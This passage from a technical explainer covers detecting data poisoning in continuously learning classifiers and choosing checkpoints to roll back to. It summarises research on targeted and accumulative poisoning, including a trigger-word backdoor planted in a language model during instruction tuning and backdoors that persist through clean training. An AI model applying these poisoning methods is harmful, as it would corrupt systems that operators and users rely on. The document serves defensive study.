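Suppose the checkpoint classifies 450 of 500 messages correctly and the current model 440. If the checkpoint's 90% accuracy is treated as known, the current model's score is only 1.5 standard errors below it, which is not enough for an alarm. But the two models may differ on only 20 messages, with the checkpoint correct on 15 and the current model on five. If neither model were better, a split at least this favourable to the checkpoint would occur about 2% of the time. McNemar's test uses this split to compare the models, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes it as the standard way to compare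 two classifiers on the same data.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of examples such a comparison needs. For a one-sided test with the same error rates as before, it becomes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the difference in accuracy and d is the share of examples that exactly one model gets right. With δ at 2% and d at 4%, the operator needs about 610 examples, a fifth of the number in each of two separate samples. If d is 10%, the number rises to about 1,540. In 40 comparisons between language models, Kotawala found that the usual formula for separate samples asked for a median of 2.15 times as many examples. Two versions of one classifier usually agree more often than two unrelated models, so the saving for an online learner may be larger.

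The comparison can also require fewer labels, because examples on which the models agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the example with 500 messages, the operator would have to label only the 20 on which they disagree. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, use this in a system that tests each new version of a model. Their basic method needs more than 46,000 labels to measure one model's accuracy to within a percentage point with 99.99% reliability. Measuring the difference between two versions equally precisely takes about 2,200 labels if their predictions differ on at most 10% of examples.

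Small losses in accuracy can add up unnoticed when an operator compares each version only with the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug can be slightly worse than the last. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules. Rules that limited the total number of bad approvals over time reduced it, while still approving most of the improvements that the simple rules did. A spam filter's operator can get some of the same protection by also comparing each new version with one old, trusted checkpoint.

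### Repeated checks and false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to each check separately. If an operator runs 50 independent checks, about one a week for a year, and the classifier never gets worse, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a check repeated enough times is practically certain to raise a false alarm. Checking overlapping windows of past data makes the problem worse, according to *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020).

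The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. Each of the 50 checks then has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. This requires a larger test set, because detecting a fall to 88% now takes about 3,600 examples per check instead of 1,470. Another option is to repeat the test on fresh examples after each alarm and act only if the second test also raises an alarm. That lowers the chance of a false alarm in 50 weeks from 92% to 12%, but if each test detects a real fall 80% of the time, both detect it only 64% of the time.

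A sequential test lets the operator check the result after every example and continue indefinitely. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%, the operator starts with E = 1, then multiplies E by 0.12/0.10 = 1.2 for each wrong prediction and by 0.88/0.90 ≈ 0.978 for each correct one. If accuracy is still 90%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so E has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. If accuracy has fallen to 88%, E tends to grow and reaches 20 after roughly 1,450 examples on average.

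If the attack starts late, E will have shrunk by then and will take longer to reach 20. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) explains how to turn a sequential test into a detector for changes that may begin at any time. The operator then has to balance the average time between false alarms against the average delay in detecting a real change.

*Who Drifted* (2026) compares a sequential test with an ordinary rolling test in systems where one language model judges another's answers. When nothing had changed, the rolling test gave false alarms on 75% of the data streams from one data set and 67% from another, while the sequential test gave them on 3%.

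However, the guarantee behind a sequential test can fail on real data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used such a test to monitor a system that corrects forecasts as new data arrive. On artificial data that met the test's assumptions, at most one run in 60 raised an alarm. On untampered real data, all 135 runs raised one, although the theory allowed for only about seven. This was partly because the monitored scores came from a model that was itself adapting. When Han and Qu ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, all 60 runs still raised alarms.

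The automatic response to these alarms did more harm than the original problem. On a weather data set, it made one brief episode of large errors about 12 times worse, and the system failed completely with two of the three forecasting models. Testing on a random sample of held-out examples avoids some of the dependence that made this monitor unreliable, but an operator should still find out how often alarms occur when nothing is wrong before letting them trigger rollbacks automatically.

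With enough data, a test can detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.9%, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that it is often better to leave a model alone after such a small decline. It proposes alarms only for changes larger than a set tolerance. Confirming that a drop exceeds the tolerance takes more data than detecting the drop. If the operator tolerates accuracy as low as 89%, confirming that a filter at 88% has fallen below that level takes about 6,200 examples.

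### What average accuracy misses

Suppose an attack makes the filter block every message from one company, whose mail makes up 1% of the total. Overall accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point. If the filter used to be 90% accurate, both overall and on this company's mail, overall accuracy falls to 89.1%. A random held-out set would need about 7,000 messages to reveal that drop reliably, but ten legitimate messages from the company would be enough, because the filter would normally get about nine right and now gets none.

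In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) show that such attacks are practical. With 126 poisoned examples, they raised the error rate on one group of similar CIFAR-10 images to 74%, while accuracy on the other images stayed close to normal. The attacker didn't need to know the exact training data or alter any image after training. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines why some groups are more vulnerable than others, which could help operators decide which groups to test most carefully.

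Measuring accuracy separately for each class is an easy first step. If 10% of mail is spam and a filter goes from catching 90% of it to catching 70%, overall accuracy falls by only two points. Feng and colleagues would approve an update only if neither class's accuracy falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. They also suggest setting a minimum accuracy for subgroups of patients, and a spam filter's operator could do the same for languages, senders or topics.

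To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% within one group, the operator needs about 70 examples from that group, so 20 groups need 1,400. But 20 tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Correcting for this doubles the requirement to about 140 per group, or 2,800 in all.

Operators also have to guess which groups an attacker might choose. Curated cases help detect attacks on the most valuable targets, such as messages from a bank, but, like Reject On Negative Impact, they miss attacks on targets that nobody foresaw.

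Confidence scores can reveal damage before any prediction changes. The first false label about "prize" changed the two-word filter's weights from (2, −1) to (1, −1). The filter still classified a message containing only "prize" correctly, but the message's score fell from 2 to 1, so a record of scores would have shown the decline one step before the error. Since a perceptron's scores also shrink when all its weights shrink together, the operator should divide each score by the length of the weight vector. Here the divided score still falls, from 0.89 to 0.71.

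If a classifier produces probabilities, the operator can check whether they match the outcomes. For example, if a filter gives 100 messages an 80% probability of being spam, about 80 of them should be spam. Farran developed a sequential test for this kind of mismatch. On a standard simulated data stream, it detected changes about as often as the best existing methods, but it was much slower to detect changes that affected only some kinds of input, which is a drawback for finding targeted attacks.

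*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses estimated errors instead of new labels to test whether large errors have become more common. Its guarantee on false alarms holds only if the estimates remain about as reliable in use as they were on the original data. Poisoning could make them less reliable, particularly if the error estimator learns from the same false labels as the classifier.

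A good score today is also weak evidence that accuracy will hold after the next update. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports simulated attacks that kept an image classifier's accuracy steady until a single update cut it from 82% to 28%.

In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) responded with a method that looks for the poisoned examples themselves. It compares the current model's output on each incoming example with that of an older checkpoint. Poisoned examples tended to produce larger differences than clean ones, and the method corrects suspicious examples before the model learns from them. With this method, the final update lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.8 points, compared with 25.3 without a defence and 4.6 when the researchers limited the size of each update. The method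 did not lower accuracy on clean data.

The method gave only partial protection. Accuracy had already fallen from 86.3% to 81.2% before the final update, and on two other data sets the method did little better than existing defences. Clean examples of an unfamiliar kind can also produce large differences, so the operator must set the threshold with trusted data. The comparison does give operators another reason to keep old checkpoints, even if they never restore them.

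### When the test set is out of date

Drift can make a held-out set overstate or understate a classifier's accuracy. Suppose the operator of a mail filter collected test messages in January, and by June 30% of incoming mail is of a new kind. If the filter classifies 90% of the old kind and 60% of the new kind correctly, its real accuracy is 81%, but its accuracy on the January set is still 90%.

A filter can also score worse on an old test because it has adapted to its users. If users now consider certain newsletters spam, and these make up 3% of the January messages, a filter that has learned the change loses up to three percentage points on the old labels. If the operator responds by rolling back, the restored filter will make the mistakes that users have been correcting.

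A change in the mix of classes can also change the score. A filter that catches 80% of spam and lets through 98% of legitimate mail is 96.2% accurate when a tenth of mail is spam. If a spam campaign raises that share to 40%, the same filter is 90.8% accurate on current mail. Its accuracy on each class stays the same, which is another reason to measure the classes separately.

To distinguish drift from damage, an operator can run a fixed checkpoint and the current model on both old and new test messages. Renggli and colleagues note that their system can't detect drift because it tests many models on one fixed test set, whereas detecting drift means testing one fixed model on a series of test sets. The two comparisons together suggest a likely cause:

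| Old test messages | New test messages | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Current model as good as the checkpoint | Both models worse than before | Drift that the current model hasn't learned |
| Current model worse than the checkpoint | Current model better than the checkpoint | Successful adaptation |
| Current model worse than the checkpoint | Current model worse than the checkpoint | Poisoning or another fault in the updates |

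An attack on a few inputs may barely change any of the four scores, and poisoning can occur at the same time as drift. The new messages also need trustworthy labels, which are hardest to get when people disagree about which labels are now correct.

### Poisoned, leaked and overused test sets

If an operator takes test messages from the same public stream as the training data, the test will contain false labels too. When someone has flipped a random tenth of the labels, a filter with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74%. The test therefore measures a ten-point drop in accuracy as eight points, but still ranks the two filters correctly.

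Coordinated false labels can make a damaged filter score higher than an undamaged one. Suppose an attacker gets all "prize" spam labelled legitimate, including in the test set, where it makes up 2% of messages. A filter that has learned the false rule is then marked correct on all of these messages, while an undamaged one is marked wrong. If the filters are otherwise equally accurate, the damaged one scores two percentage points higher, and the operator may replace a good checkpoint with a bad one.

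More test data doesn't correct this kind of bias. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) simulated series of ten proposed updates, some of which lowered the true score by 0.10. When the evaluator overstated each update's benefit by 0.25, the test accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series, whether it used 5,000 or 80,000 examples per update. A version that estimated the bias from a separate trusted sample accepted no harmful updates. But with 5,000 examples in each sample, it accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates, and it needed 20,000 to accept them all. When the trusted sample led it to underestimate the bias as 0.05, it accepted harmful updates in every series.

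If held-out examples leak into the training data, the classifier may do better on them than on new messages. An attacker who obtains the held-out examples can choose false labels that still let the classifier pass the check. Even an attacker who learns only which updates pass can gradually work out what the check covers.

Honest developers can also make a test set unreliable by using its results to choose their next model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with random labels, for which no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%. They built a classifier from 500 of 10,000 features, selected because they happened to match the labels in both the training set and the held-out set, which had 10,000 examples each. The classifier's accuracy on the held-out set was over 63% because they had used that set to select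 the features. The same bias arises when an operator tests many checkpoints and picks the one with the highest score.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits how much each answer reveals about the held-out set. It compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the training figure. Otherwise it reports the held-out figure with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false result.

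Thresholdout is less suited to detecting poisoning. In the experiment, it treated figures within about four points of each other as close. Its answers could therefore be off by about four points, too much to detect a two-point fall. It also assumes that the training and held-out data come from the same distribution. Poisoned training data violate this assumption, and the resulting differences could use up the budget quickly.

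Renggli and colleagues instead make the test set large enough for a planned number of uses and warn the operator when it needs replacing. For 32 models, measuring accuracy to within a percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes about 63,000 labels if the developers never learn the results. If they learn after each test whether the model passed, it takes about 157,000, because the guarantee has to cover every possible sequence of 32 pass-or-fail results. If they replace the test set as soon as a model passes, 63,000 labels are enough, because until then they have learned only that every model failed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) reduces the data needed by requiring developers to specify in advance how they would update the model.

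Operators of public classifiers can't expect contributors to follow such a plan, and an attacker can submit far more than 32 updates. Operators can reveal less about the test set by testing each day's updates together and not announcing the result. Contributors can still query the released classifier to see whether it has changed, so operators also have to keep renewing the test set.

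## Which checkpoint to restore and what is lost by restoring it

Testing on held-out data can show that accuracy has fallen, but not how far back the operator should go. A checkpoint that is too recent still contains poisoned updates, while restoring one that is too old discards honest updates unnecessarily.

### The steps of a rollback

Much of the work has to happen before any attack. The operator saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records every example in order, along with its label and the account that sent it. When a check raises an alarm, the operator can then:

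1. stop learning from new examples, but keep recording them
2. score the saved checkpoints on the same held-out messages
3. find where the scores begin to decline, and look in the record for accounts that sent false labels around that time
4. restore a checkpoint from before the first of those labels
5. block the accounts
6. resume training from the restored checkpoint.

Suppose a spam filter saves a checkpoint every 1,000 examples. After example 4,200, an attacker starts supplying a tenth of the examples, all with false labels. The operator notices at example 7,000 and restores the checkpoint from example 4,000. This discards 3,000 examples, 200 from before the attack and 2,800 from during it. A tenth of those 2,800 are poisoned, so the rollback removes 280 poisoned examples and 2,720 clean ones, almost ten clean examples for each poisoned one.

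More generally, if the attack starts at example a, the operator notices at example b and the restored checkpoint dates from example c, the number of clean examples lost is

(a − c) + (1 − p)(b − a)

where p is the attacker's share. The first part depends on how often the operator saves checkpoints, and the second on how quickly someone notices the attack. *ECRM*, a 2021 paper on recovering from server failures, gives the arithmetic for the first part. With checkpoints every T units of time, a failure wipes out between 0 and T units of work, or T/2 on average. The same average applies to an attack that starts at a random moment. With p = 0.10, the average losses of clean examples are:

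| Examples between checkpoints | Noticed after 500 examples | Noticed after 2,800 | Noticed after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 2,570 | 9,050 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 3,020 | 9,500 |
| 5,000 | 2,950 | 5,020 | 11,500 |

Saving a checkpoint every 100 examples instead of every 1,000 preserves only 450 more clean examples, while detecting the poisoning after 500 examples instead of 2,800 preserves 2,070 more. Detecting it that early may not be possible, though, because 50 false labels may do too little damage to show up in a test.

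### How many checkpoints to keep

Frequent checkpoints of a small classifier take up very little storage. A perceptron with 1,000 weights takes up about 8 kilobytes, so saving it every 100 examples over a stream of a million examples needs about 80 megabytes.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance that learns continuously and whose models usually take up several terabytes. Liu, Zou and colleagues expected to need frequent snapshots, but found that saving once a day caused almost no loss of quality, because a failure affects only one of about 1,000 servers. With 15 million daily users and one failure every ten days, each failure loses a day's feedback from about 15,000 users. A rollback after poisoning would have to restore all the servers, and so lose a day's feedback from all 15 million. The finding therefore doesn't show that daily snapshots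 are enough for recovering from an attack.

If the operator deletes checkpoints after a week and an attack goes unnoticed for a month, no clean checkpoint is left. An operator short of storage can keep recent checkpoints at short intervals and older ones at longer intervals.

### Why the highest score can be misleading

It is tempting to restore whichever checkpoint scores best. In the example, the scores on 500 held-out messages might be as follows.

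| Checkpoint | Correct out of 500 | Poisoned examples received so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 444 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 448 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 451 | 80 |
| 6,000 | 439 | 180 |
| 7,000 | 422 | 280 |

The checkpoint from example 5,000 has the highest score, but only by three messages, which could easily be chance. Restoring it instead of the one from example 4,000 would keep 920 more clean examples, but also 80 poisoned ones.

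The more checkpoints the operator compares, the more luck is likely to have raised the best score. If 20 checkpoints were all 90% accurate and each faced a different 500 messages, the best would score about 92.5% on average. Testing them all on the same messages reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A cautious operator can treat close scores as ties and restore the oldest of the tied checkpoints. But the checkpoint from 3,000 is only seven messages behind the best one, and restoring it would lose another 1,000 clean examples.

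A classifier's accuracy can keep rising while it learns from poisoned examples. Suppose the attack had begun when the filter was a perceptron with 80% accuracy. Every 100 examples would cause 18 clean updates and eight poisoned ones, so the filter could keep improving, but more slowly and to a lower maximum accuracy. Its scores would not decline, and the highest-scoring checkpoint would probably be a late one, after many poisoned updates. Some attackers try to conceal poisoning in this way, and Pang and colleagues showed that a model can score normally until the update that ruins it.

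The record of who submitted each example is often a better guide than the checkpoints' scores. If the operator traces the false labels to a few accounts that first appeared just after example 4,200, the right checkpoint to restore is the one saved at example 4,000, even if another checkpoint scores higher.

### Early stopping in 2022 and 2023

Two studies of neural networks measured how well early stopping, which means keeping an earlier checkpoint instead of the final model, protects against poisoning. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. In each version, every training image had been altered, mostly too slightly to notice, but the labels were still correct. They compared the classifier's highest accuracy during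 training with its accuracy at the end.

In 15 of the 25 cases, peak accuracy was more than ten percentage points above final accuracy. The most extreme attack left the classifier with 8.15% accuracy, worse than guessing among ten classes, but it had reached 57.3% early in training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call early stopping a passive defence, since people who suspect nothing would still choose the checkpoint with the best held-out score. Early stopping didn't help under one attack, because the classifier never exceeded 24.5% and there was no good checkpoint to choose. The attacks that the classifier learned fastest tended to have the lowest peaks.

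These peaks somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers found them on the test set itself. The attacks were also indiscriminate, so the held-out score measured the relevant damage, which was the loss of overall accuracy.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined a targeted attack in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They trained a language model with three billion parameters on ten data sets for judging sentiment and abusive language, with about 500 examples in each. They placed 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond and had positive labels among these examples. After ten epochs, the model classified 92.8% of new negative texts containing the name as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts was unaffected, so the score was a poor guide to whether the model had been poisoned.

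After two epochs, the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time, and ordinary accuracy was 4.5 points lower than after ten. The model learned the false association later than the task itself, probably because the poisoned examples were unusual. An operator who chose between these two checkpoints by held-out accuracy would have picked the later one, where the attack succeeded more often. Wan and colleagues point out that a victim who doesn't know about the attack has to decide how much accuracy to give up as a precaution.

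The early checkpoint also helped to find the poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues ranked the training examples by how badly the model fitted their labels, then counted how many they would have to delete to remove half of the poison. This was 6.3% of the training set with the model from the second epoch, but 53.2% with the model from the sixth, which had learned to fit the false labels. Deleting the 6.3% and retraining reduced the attack's success rate to 35.2% and lowered accuracy by three points. An operator who doesn't restore an old checkpoint may therefore still want one for finding bad examples.

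In both studies the poison was present from the first epoch, so earlier checkpoints contained less of it but none was clean. The operator of an online learner can do better by restoring a checkpoint from before the attack, which contains no poison.

### What researchers have found since

If an operator restores a checkpoint that already contains some poison, further training on clean examples may not remove its effect quickly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments that planted a backdoor in a language model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data. The attack worked about equally well each time, so a longer clean history gave no protection. Continued training on clean data weakened the backdoor only slowly. This is a reason to restore a checkpoint from before the attack began, even if doing so loses some clean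 examples.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) offer more hopeful evidence about early stopping, though their experiments involved no attacker. They trained language models to write insecure code, which made some of them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Of seven training runs with this side effect, five had a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant increase in harmful answers. But when they trained models on reckless medical advice, the side effect appeared much earlier, and no checkpoint met that standard. The medical advice was closer in subject to the questions that measured harm, so the models could hardly learn to give it without also giving harmful answers to those questions.

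Schreiber and Goldstein tested every checkpoint for the two problems they had in mind, harmful answers and untruthfulness. Only five of the 15 runs with either problem had both, so testing for just one would have missed many affected runs. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have a specific test to run.

### Choosing by the attacker's influence

An operator who knows who the attackers are can choose a checkpoint by how much those attackers had influenced it. In *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) do this for federated learning. For each stored round, their method calculates how different the combined update would have been without the malicious contributors. It adds up these differences and restores the latest model for which the total stays below a set fraction of the honest contributors' influence,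 30% in the experiments. The honest contributors then continue training from that model.

With 20 contributors and 40 rounds of training, the method went back to rounds 5–7 when few contributors were malicious, and to round 2 or 3 when half were. Starting from a later round saves work, but Jiang and colleagues note that it often loosens their guarantee of how close the repaired model is to one retrained from scratch.

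Such a limit would probably allow the spam filter's checkpoint from example 5,000, since only 80 of the examples it was trained on were poisoned. That may be a sensible trade if the attack was indiscriminate. But if all 80 were false reports about one company's mail, they could block that company's mail even with a small total influence, so the operator should restore the checkpoint from example 4,000 instead.

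### Lost adaptation to drift

The main objection to rollback is that the classifier loses what it learned from the discarded examples. If 900 honest examples arrive each day, replacing the 2,720 lost in the scenario takes about three days.

How much is lost by restoring an older checkpoint depends on how fast the task changes. Liu and colleagues compared models that kept learning with models that had stopped, measuring how often each ranked a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. On two days of public data, updating every half hour raised this from 79.4% to 79.8%. On a live advertising system at ByteDance, continuous learning improved the same measure by 14% to 18%. Restoring a slightly older checkpoint would hardly affect the first model but could make the second much worse.

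Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how resetting affects accuracy. They studied image classifiers that adapt to changing conditions by training on their own predictions. Errors build up in these classifiers until they assign everything to a few classes. One existing remedy restores the original model every 1,000 batches. About 40% of these resets lowered accuracy, by 11.55 points on average, while the helpful ones raised it by 4.32. After a harmful reset, the classifier needed an average of 214 batches to recover.

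Lim and colleagues instead reset a model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated, and then only in the layers nearest the output, where the corruption starts. Harmful resets were almost as common as helpful ones, but they lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points on average and recovery took 32 batches, so resetting was still worthwhile overall. In a broader test with another adaptation method, average accuracy was 33.9% without resets, 35.4% with resets at fixed intervals and 38.3% with Lim and colleagues' resets. The errors came from drift, not an attacker, so these figures are only a rough guide to poisoning.

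The operator of a perceptron could try something similar by restoring only the weights of words that appear in the poisoned examples. This would keep what the filter has learned about other words, although some of their weights will have changed in response to the poisoned weights. If the operator can identify the clean examples, replaying them after the rollback is a more complete solution. If the operator replays all 2,720, the only loss is the time this takes.

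### Attackers who return or provoke a rollback

Rollback restores the classifier's weaknesses along with its accuracy. If the attacker opens new accounts and starts again, the filter in the example learns for another 2,800 examples, fails and goes back to 4,000. The attacker can repeat this indefinitely with 280 false labels each time, preventing the filter from making lasting progress. On a public blockchain, the attacker can also see which weights were restored and resubmit a sequence of examples that worked before.

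The operator needs to block the source of the poisoned data before learning resumes, or the same source could poison the restored model. Where new accounts are easy to open, the operator also needs to test or filter updates for a while after a rollback, and can use the poisoned examples from the first attack to recognise later ones. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a recovery scheme, similar to FedRecover, that is meant to withstand repeated attacks. A strict threshold for abnormal updates flags too many updates and requires more computation, while a loose one may let harmful updates back in.

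An attacker might also poison the model in order to trigger a rollback. Suppose users have spent a week teaching the filter to recognise a new spam campaign. The spammer submits a burst of crude false labels about other mail, accuracy falls, and an automatic rule restores last week's checkpoint, which lets the campaign through again. This threat seems to be untested, but the harmful resets that Lim and colleagues measured suggest that a needless rollback can do real damage. The operator can make this attack less effective by requiring the old checkpoint to beat the current model on recent messages before it goes live, and by replaying honest reports afterwards. Having a person approve each rollback would also help, but it would slow the response to real attacks.

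### Users who split between forks

If users of a corrupted public classifier follow Harris's advice and fork it, their separate test sets may lead them to start from different checkpoints. On the fitness data, users who reacted to different drops in the perceptron's accuracy could have created several versions of a classifier that later recovered anyway.

Splitting the classifier into forks makes each fork easier to attack. If honest users send 1,000 examples a day and an attacker sends 100, the attacker controls about 9% of the stream. If the users divide equally between two forks and the attacker concentrates on one, the attacker's share of that fork's stream rises to 17%. With four forks, it is 29%. Each fork also receives fewer honest examples, so it adapts to drift more slowly.

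Someone who only wants predictions can go back to an earlier version without dividing the contributors, by using its weights without training them further and still sending examples to the version that most people use. Since the examples are public, the people who run one fork can also copy vetted examples from another, though on a blockchain they would pay a second fee for each. A vote to restore one checkpoint for everybody, as in the system by Alhaidari and colleagues, keeps the contributors together but forces the same choice on users who found a different version better in their own tests.
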